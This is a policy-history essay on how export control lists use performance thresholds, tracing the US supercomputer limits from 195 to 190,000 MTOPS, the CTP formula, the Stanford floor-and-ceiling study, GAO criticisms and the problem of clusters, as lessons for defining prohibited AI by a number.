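# Obsolescence of Performance Parameters in Export Control Lists, and What It Implies for a Permanent Definition of Prohibited AI

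## How export control lists use numbers

An export control list is a list of goods, software and technology that nobody may send abroad without a government license. Some forty countries coordinate their lists, mainly to keep militarily useful technology away from rivals, embargoed states and terrorist groups without disrupting other trade. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to deal with than tanks and missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's research agency for technical questions, gave jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as examples in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979).

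No government wants to license every computer, so an export control list has to specify which ones need a license. For more than sixty years, drafters have mostly done this with numbers.

Early control lists simply named technologies. The entire British entry for computers in 1954, reproduced in Evans's *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), was "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines." From 1958 onwards, by Evans's account, drafters also listed the technologies' properties, with a value for each. By 1976 the computer entry filled three two-column pages. A simple example of the method is a 1972 electronics entry, which covered circuit assemblies with more than 75 parts per cubic inch. Here parts per cubic inch is the performance parameter, the measurable property that decides whether the control applies, and 75 is the threshold, the value above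 which it applies.

### Reading an entry

The Commerce Control List is the US list of dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that keeps the list, publishes instructions for reading it as part of its regulations. *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out ten categories, such as electronics, computers, and lasers and sensors. Each category has the same five groups: equipment, test and production gear, materials, software, and technology (which here means know-how, such as blueprints or training). Every entry has a code, such as 3A001, in which the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment, and the first 0 for national security, the main reason for the control.

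The paragraphs below the heading describe the items, often with parameters and thresholds. The entry also gives the reasons for control, each of which corresponds to a column in a separate table, the Country Chart, whose rows are destinations. An X in that column for a destination means that the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies.

In a hypothetical example from BIS, an exporter wants to ship a $10,000 item to Chad. The item fits an entry controlled for national security and antiterrorism reasons. The sale needs a license because Chad has an X in the national security column, though it has none in the antiterrorism column. One exception covers low-value shipments, but only up to $5,000 for this entry. Another exception may still apply, so the exporter checks its conditions.

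The threshold determines only whether an item falls under the entry. Whether the item needs a license depends largely on the destination, so the same machine may go freely to one country and need a license for another. In most cases, crossing the threshold means that an official can review the sale beforehand and refuse it, not that the sale is banned.

### Who writes the lists

Today's lists descend from those of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China. Its founders completed the framework in November 1949, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It was not based on a treaty, and the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* calls it a "gentleman's agreement", with no standing in international law.

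Any member could propose a change to the CoCom list, but every member could veto it. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposals at least four months ahead. Other members could respond with counterproposals, and the members then discussed the drafts in two rounds. According to Evans, the United States usually proposed the additions, and until the 1990s it also kept vetoing removals, even of items that technical progress had made less important militarily.

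*Multilateral Export Control Policy* reprints a count of the items under embargo: 86 in November 1949, 285 in early 1952, 118 by July 1958 and 149 in 1976. These counts are a poor guide to how strict the controls were. Entries grew longer largely because drafters kept adding qualifications, and each qualification tended to exempt something from control. By 1990 the members were so dissatisfied with the result that they started again from an empty list and required anyone who wanted an item on it to justify including it.

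CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994. Governments agreed on its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997). The new arrangement took over CoCom's last list with little change. It now has 42 member states, including Russia, and is not aimed at a single adversary. Its members agree on the list together, but each government decides for itself how to apply it, which NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* identifies as a large difference from CoCom.

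Evans describes the yearly cycle for changing an entry. A member government drafts a proposal over the winter, on a form with thirteen sections, and circulates it in early March. Members submit about sixty proposals in an average year. Technical specialists from the member states, sitting as the Experts Group, argue over them for two weeks in spring and two more in autumn, with informal bargaining in between. Whatever they agree on goes to the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually in December. The Plenary decides by consensus, so one objecting government can stop a change.

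The proposer has to show that the item is a major or key element of some military capability. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) lists further tests, including whether governments can control the item's export effectively and whether anyone can write "a clear and objective specification" of it. Another test is foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get the same item from suppliers outside the control. If a factory in a non-member country sells the item to anyone, a license requirement mostly moves sales to that factory.

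Members can also put an expiry date on an entry's wording by adding a "Validity Note", which commits them to review the entry by that date. If they don't, the wording reverts to the previous version. The people who run the lists revise them constantly and expect to do so. The current edition, on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, includes amendments from December 2025.

None of this has legal force until each government writes it into its own rules. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so by publishing a regulation. Its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) came out in March 2021, about fifteen months after the meeting whose decisions it carried out. Evans estimates that getting from first draft to national law takes a year or more, often much more, so the specialists have to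 guess where a technology will be by the time their number takes effect.

The Commerce Control List also has entries that no other government agreed to, and BIS can change those without consent from abroad. Congress sometimes adds a domestic requirement. For high-performance computers, it required the president to justify any change of threshold to Congress.

### Why a number

Governments once tried to control dual-use goods by their purpose. In the nineteenth century they did this through the rules on contraband, goods that a country at war could seize from neutral ships. The US Supreme Court held in 1866, in a case about the ship *Peterhoff*, that goods with both peaceful and military uses were contraband only when actually on their way to the enemy's army or navy. This rule was sensible but very hard to apply to actual cargo. An international declaration of 1909 kept the same test for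 a category that included food, fuel and horseshoes. During the two world wars governments gave up on the distinction and added one item after another to the contraband lists, until neutrals could ship nothing freely.

Under Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, which Evans reprints, entries should use parameters that industry already knows, each with a threshold. Drafters should avoid "subjective controls", which treat the same item differently depending on what the buyer does with it. The guidelines' example of a subjective control is a microprocessor entry on Wassenaar's own list that exempts circuits for civilian cars and trains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) likewise describes the US list as mostly a "positive" list, which defines items by parameters such as accuracy, speed and wavelength, in units such as hertz, horsepower and microns, rather than by what a designer intended.

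Numerical limits are practical first for the exporter, who reads the list before any official does. The CIA thought that reliance on exporters to report their own sales was perhaps CoCom's greatest weakness, and every later system has depended on them to some degree. A seller has the product's data sheet but often doesn't know what the buyer is planning, and may not know what the engineers had in mind when they designed the product ten years ago. With a number, an honest company can classify its own goods in an afternoon, and a customs officer who doubts the answer can check the data sheet or send the item to a laboratory. In court, a prosecutor can use an instrument to prove that a laser puts out more than 100 watts, but would need evidence of somebody's intentions to prove that it was "for weapons".

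Export controls still depend partly on an item's purpose. The separate Munitions List, which covers arms proper, relies heavily on the phrase "specially designed for military use". Since 2003, Wassenaar's members have also had an understanding that exporters need permission to ship unlisted items if the destination is under an arms embargo and the exporter's government warns that the items may have a military use. This covers some items that the numerical thresholds do not, but only when somebody knows about the military use beforehand.

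### The number as a stand-in

Governments control goods by parts per cubic inch as a proxy for a use that nobody can measure at the border. A proposal from February 2007, which Evans reprints with the country's name removed, shows how this works.

At the time, Wassenaar's list covered certain infrared lasers if they turned more than 12 percent of the electricity they drew into light and put out more than 100 watts. In late 2006, a new kind of fiber laser came on the market. It was small, light and efficient enough to run on a battery, and its very narrow bandwidth made its infrared light easy to convert to visible light. The government behind the change worried that somebody would use it to build a portable weapon for dazzling soldiers, dangerous to the naked eye at hundreds of meters or more, so it proposed lowering the limit from 100 watts to 5 for lasers with a bandwidth of 100 megahertz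 or less.

The new wording would have given figures in watts, megahertz and percentages, all of which a laboratory can check, without mentioning weapons or fiber lasers. Only the justification, which never becomes part of the list, linked those figures to dazzling soldiers. That link was a judgment about what engineers could do with such lasers in 2007, and it could become outdated while the entry stayed the same.

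### How a number goes out of date

Parameters become obsolete in more than one way. Each needs a different fix, so it helps to name them separately. The examples here are invented.

*Outdated level.* Suppose a list covers any camera that takes more than 1,000 frames per second, because weapons laboratories use such cameras to film explosions. Fifteen years later, ordinary phones exceed that threshold. Frames per second is still a fair measure of how well a camera films an explosion, so the obvious repair is to raise the threshold.

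A metric becomes outdated when it stops tracking the capability that the drafters chose it to measure. Suppose a list controls boat engines with a cylinder volume over three liters, because bigger engines make faster patrol boats. Then manufacturers start fitting turbochargers, and a boat with a two-liter engine can outrun one with an old four-liter engine. Raising or lowering the threshold won't fix the list, because slow and fast engines can now have the same volume. The drafters need a different measurement, such as horsepower.

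The unit that a list controls can become outdated. Suppose a list covers any pump that moves more than 1,000 liters a minute, and a buyer connects ten pumps that each move 900 liters a minute to one pipe. Liters per minute is the right measurement and 1,000 may be the right value, but the list rates each pump separately, and the capability now comes from all ten together. Changing the threshold won't help much unless the drafters are willing to control small pumps that are common on farms.

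Real cases are less clear-cut. The laser proposal addressed a metric that was only partly outdated, since watts still mattered but were no longer a sufficient measure on their own, and it changed both the measurement and the level.

A threshold can be too strict or too loose. The more common complaint, and the one manufacturers make, is that it becomes too strict as ordinary products improve past it, leaving officials to license goods that anyone can buy in a shop. But the 100-watt limit was too loose for the new lasers from the day they went on sale. A government can also make a threshold too loose by raising it too far. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report from Congress's audit office, objected that an increase in the US computer threshold would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build for themselves. Officials had justified the increase by pointing to how widely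 available such computers were. Both claims can be true, so the same threshold can look too strict to a company losing sales to foreign rivals and too loose to a defense ministry, in the same year and on the same facts.

### A boundary with no end date

A permanent ban on certain kinds of AI would also need a boundary, one that developers, inspectors and courts could use to tell which systems were prohibited. A number is the obvious candidate, for the same reasons that it appealed to the people who wrote export lists. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power suits regulators unusually well, in part because they can measure and verify it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. The paper also recommends that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies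 they control.

Export control lists have always had regular upkeep, with scheduled reviews, expiry notes and specialists who meet every year to revise the numbers. A permanent definition of prohibited AI would have to do without most of this, so any number in it might lose its meaning over time.

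## The first computer speed limits, 1984–1996

In the early 1980s, supercomputers were easy to control. Only a few existed, and American firms had built almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). Each machine cost tens of millions of dollars and needed special cooling and power. The manufacturer's engineers had to install it and help run it, so the seller generally knew where it was. The US government mainly wanted to keep such machines out of foreign nuclear weapons programs, though it also worried about their use in codebreaking and submarine detection.

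Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer needed a US license to go to a communist country. By then, factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and no agency could keep track of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the license requirement for the first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995). Officials now needed a threshold to separate ordinary computers from supercomputers, and they kept changing it over the next decade.

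### The agreement with Japan

Japanese firms had also begun to build supercomputers, so the United States could no longer restrict the supply alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their export rules. For the first seven years they worked from a list naming the ten or so fastest machines, without a general definition of a supercomputer. The US Commerce Department applied the same rules to any new computer that exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. Scientific programs use floating-point arithmetic for very large, very small and fractional numbers. A buyer might have to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, and limits on who could use it.

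A list of names makes clear which machines it covers, but the two governments never published the terms, and Commerce settled the conditions of each sale informally with the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues write that American companies came to feel that the decisions were arbitrary and that their Japanese competitors were treated more leniently.

In 1988 Congress required a published definition of a supercomputer. That December, Commerce proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. Manufacturers thought this too low. In January 1990 Commerce instead proposed three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with stricter safeguards for faster machines and riskier destinations. It finalized neither proposal, because the agreement with Japan needed rewriting. In June 1991 the two governments dropped the list of names and adopted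 a single threshold, 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

### How to rate a computer in MTOPS

MTOPS are the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a rating that CoCom had adopted in June 1990. Megaflops count only floating-point work, and CoCom wanted one scale for everything from desktop machines to supercomputers. It also wanted the rating to depend only on hardware, which ruled out benchmarks because the time a computer takes to run a standard program depends partly on the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP.

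In 1993, CoCom corrected some flaws in the formula. The corrected version, a three-step calculation, appears in a technical note to *Computers* (1994), a regulation from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The exporter begins with each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit, and works out its effective rate, R. For floating-point arithmetic,

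R = 1/t,

where t is the time in microseconds for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. Because t is in microseconds, R comes out in millions of operations per second. For fixed-point (essentially whole-number) arithmetic the usual formula is R = 1/(3t), with t the time for an addition, so an integer addition earns a third of the credit of a floating-point operation that takes equally long. If the element can start a new operation in every clock cycle, the exporter uses that faster rate.

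Next comes an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each number that the element handles:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length)/96.

TP is the element's theoretical performance. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so halving the word length reduces a computer's rating by less than half. An element that does both kinds of arithmetic gets the higher of its two TPs.

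The last step combines the elements, from fastest to slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + … + CₙTPₙ.

Each C is a discount for the time that processors lose passing data to one another. When each element has its own memory, C is at most 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd element, 0.60 for the 33rd to the 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to the 256th and 0.30 after that. These values fall in proportion if the data channels to an element carry less than 20 megabytes per second, but this reduction does not apply to the 2nd to the 12th elements if their TP is above 50.

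Suppose a processor has a 150-megahertz clock and completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle. These round figures are assumed, but they are plausible for a good workstation of the early 1990s. Each operation takes 1/150 of a microsecond, so R is 150. The fixed-point rate would be 50, which is lower and therefore not used. L is 1, so TP is 150. With only one element, the CTP is also 150 MTOPS, below the 195 threshold.

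Two of these processors, each with its own memory, rate 150 + 0.75 × 150 = 262.5 MTOPS when purpose-built connections join them in one machine, well above 195. Twelve rate 1,387.5. A thirteenth brings the total to exactly 1,500 if its data channels carry at least 20 megabytes per second, but only to 1,443.75 if they carry 10. If the same thirteen processors sit in separate workstations on an office network, the formula doesn't add their ratings together, and each workstation is still rated at 150 MTOPS.

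### From 195 to 1,500

Commerce published the CTP formula and the new definition of a supercomputer in February 1992. Exporters seemed pleased at first, since some older machines, such as the Cray XMS, were now free of supercomputer controls. But a workstation with a couple of good processors could reach the new threshold of 195 MTOPS. Workstation makers soon found that some of their products were legally supercomputers and subject to the same safeguards. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation company, in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limits because the company's products now exceeded them.

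The 195 MTOPS threshold was outdated, and in September 1993 an interdepartmental committee on export promotion proposed raising it to 2,000. The agreement required Japan's consent to the change. Negotiations began in October and ended in December with a threshold of 1,500 MTOPS.

In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration issued a regulation that set the US threshold at 1,500. The Bureau described this as the level agreed with the United States' partner and added that the United States was still seeking 2,000. So 2,000 was apparently the American negotiating position and not yet the American rule. McLoughlin and Fergusson give a different account, in which the United States moved to 2,000 on its own, and Japan protested and went only to 1,500.

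Even at 1,500 MTOPS, the supercomputer threshold had risen almost eightfold in two years. It was one of several thresholds in the regulation, and marked the point where the special safeguards began. Exporters could ship computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most destinations without an individual license, and computers of up to 500 or 1,000 MTOPS to many friendly countries. For Iran and Syria, the license requirement began at 6 MTOPS.

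### A floor and a ceiling

Nobody had yet given a method for choosing the threshold. In early 1995 the administration began another review, and the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study at Stanford University by Goodman and colleagues. The researchers had about three months, and set out to derive a threshold from stated premises so that others could repeat the work.

They argued that controls on fast computers make sense only under three conditions: some problems of great importance to national security must require such computers, some country of concern must have the scientists and military industry to use the answers, and governments must be able to control the machines in practice. The second condition is a matter for intelligence agencies and diplomats, but the first and third can be expressed in MTOPS, and together they give a range in which the threshold has to lie.

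The floor of the range is the speed of the best computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls, either by building it or by buying one that nobody can effectively track. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without limiting what such a country can get. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor that any military application requires. A threshold above the ceiling allows the export of computers fast enough for that application. If no military application requires a speed above the floor, no speed limit can deny a country of concern the computers it needs for military use.

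To find the floor, the Stanford team first looked at computers built in Russia, China and India. These mattered little because American machines that were hard to control had already overtaken them. The team judged how hard a machine was to control by its size, its age, the number sold, the price of the basic version, whether dealers handled the sales, and how easily a customer could add processors.

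The Silicon Graphics Challenge and the Cray CS6400 set the floor in mid-1995. A buyer could get a basic version of either, below the control threshold, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later plug in processor boards to reach the full configuration without telling the manufacturer. Companies had installed several thousand Challenge machines, many through third parties. The team assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its release, when owners begin to replace it and used machines come onto the market. This put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

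To find the ceiling, the team asked people who ran military applications for the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its CTP. It supplemented the interviews with Defense Department data on several hundred applications. Many of the research and design applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Above the floor, one group of applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included sonar development and radar image processing. Another began at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting. The viable range therefore ran from somewhat over 4,000 to a ceiling of about 7,000. A government could set the limit near the bottom of that range if it was cautious, or near the top if it cared more about sales.

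Most of the applications that had originally justified the controls no longer needed computers in the range. A country could do essentially all the basic work in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking with easily obtained computers. Very fast machines still helped the United States make its warheads safer and simulate tests, but an adversary that only wanted a working bomb didn't need such machines.

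The range also moves, because the floor rises as commercial computers improve and the requirements of any fixed task tend to fall as programmers find better algorithms. When the floor passes an application's requirement, the controls can no longer keep that application from anyone, and the government has to look for the next application with a higher requirement. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, the floor would pass the start of the 7,000 group within about two years and the start of the 10,000 group within five.

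That wouldn't necessarily end the controls. Faster computers make new applications possible, and the team warned against assuming that uncontrollable computers could eventually run every application. They recalled early predictions that the world would need fewer than a dozen computers like ENIAC, the room-sized American machine of the 1940s. But they thought most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable computers or would be able to by 2000.

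They also described how the range could close from the top. If manufacturers stopped building special supercomputers and assembled common parts into large systems instead, the most powerful machine in the world might be barely harder to get than the most powerful uncontrollable one, and no threshold could separate the two. This had not happened by 1995, when about 250 of the world's 500 fastest installations were still above the floor. They concluded that the controls would work in the near term and weaken after that, and they recommended a fresh calculation at least once a year. They also doubted that CTP alone was still a good enough measure, because it left out memory and connection speed, among other things.

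### Four groups of countries

President Clinton announced the reform on 6 October 1995, a month before Stanford published the study but after the team had done most of its work. The new rules took effect in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gave two reasons for the numbers. Computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would become widely available on open markets within two years, and computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic uses. These reasons correspond closely to the Stanford forecast for the floor and to the second group of applications.

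The reform divided the world into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | When a sale needed an individual license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers or uses; above 7,000 for everyone |
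| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Rules varied by country, with a policy of denial |

Officials assigned countries to tiers based on factors such as their weapons programs, export controls and relations with the United States. The bureau also deleted the word "supercomputer" from the regulations. A single definition was less useful once the threshold depended on the buyer's country, and it would have needed constant revision anyway. The administration designed the new levels to last only 18 to 24 months before the next review.

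For tier 3, the reform again made licensing depend on the buyer's purpose. In the bureau's example, a company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian customer in India without an individual license, but needed one if the customer was military. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines advise against subjective controls like this one, which made the exporter responsible for finding out who the customer really was. Companies also had to keep a record of every computer they exported at 2,000 MTOPS or more, including the buyer and the intended use.

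### GAO's objections

In its September 1998 review of the decision, GAO reported that Commerce approved 395 export licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. GAO cautioned that the new thresholds might not explain the whole drop. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

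GAO's main complaint was that nobody had assessed what the new levels would mean for security. The Stanford team's assignment included how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the team covered only American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government didn't collect enough data on other countries' uses. GAO found that the Defense Department hadn't made a threat assessment either, and a former official there said nobody had assigned it one. The department replied that it had done one in connection with the 1995 decision, but GAO disagreed.

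The ceiling was especially weak because it was based on what American engineers needed for American projects, and another country's needs might be different. In June 1998, two and a half years after the reform, the Department of Energy studied how fast computers could help foreign nuclear weapons programs. It concluded that they could help China's program most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons that May, might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Most of that range was below the Stanford floor, so if the floor was right, an export limit could no longer keep most of those machines from either country.

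GAO wasn't convinced that the floor was right. It found no empirical evidence for the claim that computers below certain speeds were uncontrollable. The Stanford team had never estimated what tracking them would cost, and its figure for how many units were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS if everything up to 4,000 was already beyond control. One possible reason is that, as the Stanford study acknowledged, a low threshold could still trigger a closer look at individual sales.

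GAO and Commerce also meant different things by availability. GAO looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, Japan and Germany had their own controls, and tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Commerce called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept and pointed to how widely available such computers were worldwide, whoever made them. Commerce's meaning fits the Stanford argument better, since the machines that set the floor were American and buyers could resell or expand them after delivery. But when GAO asked government agencies for cases of a country of concern expanding an American computer beyond the permitted level, the agencies provided none.

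## Repeated revisions and linked computers, 1997–2005

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, enacted in November 1997, set a computer speed threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for sales to the tier 3 countries, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Commerce had previously set such thresholds by regulation. To change this one, the president had to justify the new figure to Congress and then wait before it took effect.

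Under the act, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, a company that wanted to ship a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country first had to notify the Commerce Department. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of these five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a license; otherwise it could ship. Commerce also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

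The president's report had to cover how far other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level, and what those uses would mean for US national security. The first two requirements correspond roughly to the floor and the ceiling in the 1995 Stanford study, and the third is the threat assessment that GAO later found nobody had made in 1995. The waiting period was 180 days at first, and Congress cut it to 60 in October 2000.

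McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to the Cox report, a House committee's study of how China acquired American technology. This can't be right, because the House created the committee in 1998 and published its report in May 1999. They also say Congress was worried about weapons proliferation, a more general reason that fits the dates.

Most proposed sales were approved. From the date of the act to August 1999, GAO counted 4,092 high-performance computers approved for tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them for China. Their average rating was 3,568 MTOPS. Only 141 needed a license because of a possible military or weapons connection, and 79 of those were for India.

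The checks after delivery went less well. By January 2002, about 700 were outstanding in China, where the government decided when American officials could visit. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Commerce official testified that the backlog included computers no longer advanced enough to be subject to export controls.

### The limits for China and Russia

After the act, exporters to tier 3 faced two thresholds. They needed a license for any sale above the license level, and they had to give ten days' notice of any sale above the notification level, even if it was below the license level. The administration could raise the license level by regulation at any time, but it could raise the notification level only after the statutory wait, so the notification level usually lagged behind.

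| In force from | License level, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | License level, military buyers (MTOPS) | Notification level (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | none |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
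| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500 |
| February 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) began the series of revisions. At about the same time, the administration promised to review the levels every six months, and nearly every review led to an increase. The changes came so quickly that one contained a drafting error. The rule that raised the level to 190,000 left one paragraph at 85,000, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) had to correct it less than three weeks later.

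The Bureau of Export Administration dropped the separate limit for military buyers in October 2000. Its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explained that officials had set two limits because they judged that buyers could get or assemble a four-processor computer more easily than an eight-processor one. Officials no longer saw a difference, so they merged the limits. Rules based on the buyer's purpose still required a license for slower computers sold for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work.

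In August 2002 GAO described the whole increase as "nearly thousandfold" over eight years. The figures that fit are 195 and 190,000 MTOPS, a ratio of 974. The doubling time is the period divided by the number of doublings, and the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(974) ≈ 9.93, and 96 months / 9.93 ≈ 9.7 months.

The civilian license level for China and Russia rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average, though all of the increase came from August 1999 onward. The level for military buyers rose 95-fold, from 2,000 to 190,000, in just over two years. Comparing the old supercomputer threshold of 195 with the license level for tier 3 gives a doubling about every ten months. That comparison is less fair because it mixes two different rules, and it somewhat overstates the pace because the 195 threshold dated from 1991.

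### The Power Mac G4

In 1999, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer it advertised as a supercomputer so powerful that the US government restricted its export. People have often cited this story, which is about half true, as proof that the limits had become absurd.

The manufacturer estimated the 400-megahertz G4 processor's performance at 2,469 MTOPS, a figure GAO published that November. This was above the 2,000 MTOPS notification threshold, so a company shipping the computer to a tier 3 country, such as China or Russia, had to notify Commerce and wait up to ten days. The company needed a license to sell to a military buyer there, but not to a civilian buyer unless an agency objected, because the civilian license level was 12,300 MTOPS, about five times the computer's rating. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan faced no limit. The G4 was not legally a supercomputer, since the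 regulations had dropped that word in 1996.

It wasn't unique either. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, a processor for ordinary personal computers, rated 2,130 MTOPS and crossed the same line.

By then the administration knew that the 2,000 MTOPS level was outdated. The president had reported to Congress in July 1999 that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widespread to control, but the statutory wait kept the old level in force until 23 January 2000. After that date, both the G4 and the Athlon were well below every limit for tier 3. Without the act, the administration could have made the change in August 1999.

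### Limits set from the next machine

The president's July 1999 report concluded that the military used computers of every speed for significant work, so no speed threshold could separate militarily useful machines from harmless ones. The new levels were therefore based only on which computers were too common to control. GAO complained that neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable" was defined in law or regulation and recommended that Commerce define them, but Commerce replied that the terms required judgment.

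Officials asked manufacturers which computers they would soon be selling in quantity, then set the limit near the rating of those machines. They based the civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS on a computer with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors, due in mid-2000, which Intel expected to be rated at 12,251. They set the limit for military buyers at 6,500, just above the 6,250 rating of a four-processor machine with the same chip. In August 2000 they chose a limit of 28,000 because they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. They based the 190,000 limit on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

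Faster chips account for only about half of the rise from 12,300 to 190,000. A single Itanium rated about 6,500 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, which is 3.7 times the Xeon's rating. The rest of the rise came from the computer that officials used as their benchmark, which grew from 8 processors to 32. Multiplying 3.7 by 4 gives about 15, roughly the ratio between the two limits. Officials had to decide that 32-processor servers were now as ordinary as 8-processor ones had been, because the CTP formula did not require a larger benchmark.

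Setting limits from forecasts is defensible, because a limit based on today's products will be too low by the time the rule takes effect, especially if the law adds a wait of two to six months. But the forecasts came from companies that would profit from a higher limit, and the government did little to check them. In 1999 the Defense Department said that computers with room for four or eight processors would sell in the millions. An industry study that the department had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 for four-processor computers and fewer than 200,000 for eight-processor ones. Three of the largest sellers also told GAO that customers couldn't simply plug more Pentium III processors into an eight-processor machine, because the company had to modify the chips first.

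The Itanium forecast was worse. Defense officials said industry representatives had told them that 32-processor Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take it over if the limit stayed at 85,000. The president's report named ten companies that would make such servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one as of May 2002. The other nine included IBM, Dell, Hitachi and NEC, and company representatives said they lacked software and customers for the servers. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first three months of the year.

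Commerce could have formally studied foreign availability, but officials said they hadn't because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources. The market at stake was small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

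Commerce conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected, but argued that this did not matter. It said Itanium chips were in volume production and anyone could buy equipment and software to link computers, so the computing power was available whether or not a company sold it in a single machine. If that is right, the forecast about 32-processor servers was unnecessary, and it is odd that the president's report relied on it.

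### Linked computers

A cluster is a group of separate computers, often ordinary personal computers, linked by a network and software so that they work as one system. The software splits a large problem into parts, and the computers work on their own parts and exchange results along the way. Because CTP rates each of these computers separately, the sale of a hundred uncontrolled machines remains uncontrolled even if the customer links them into a cluster.

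In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts with a performance of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. At the time, sales to civilians in China still needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the 70,000 figure in February 2000, and its analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." GAO reported the same figure in December 2000, when the limit for tier 3 had risen to 28,000.

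Clusters had become cheap and fairly easy to build. Livermore estimated that linking the machines added 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and that the resulting cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India. Another Indian facility, which was on Commerce's list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programs, advertised its own cluster design.

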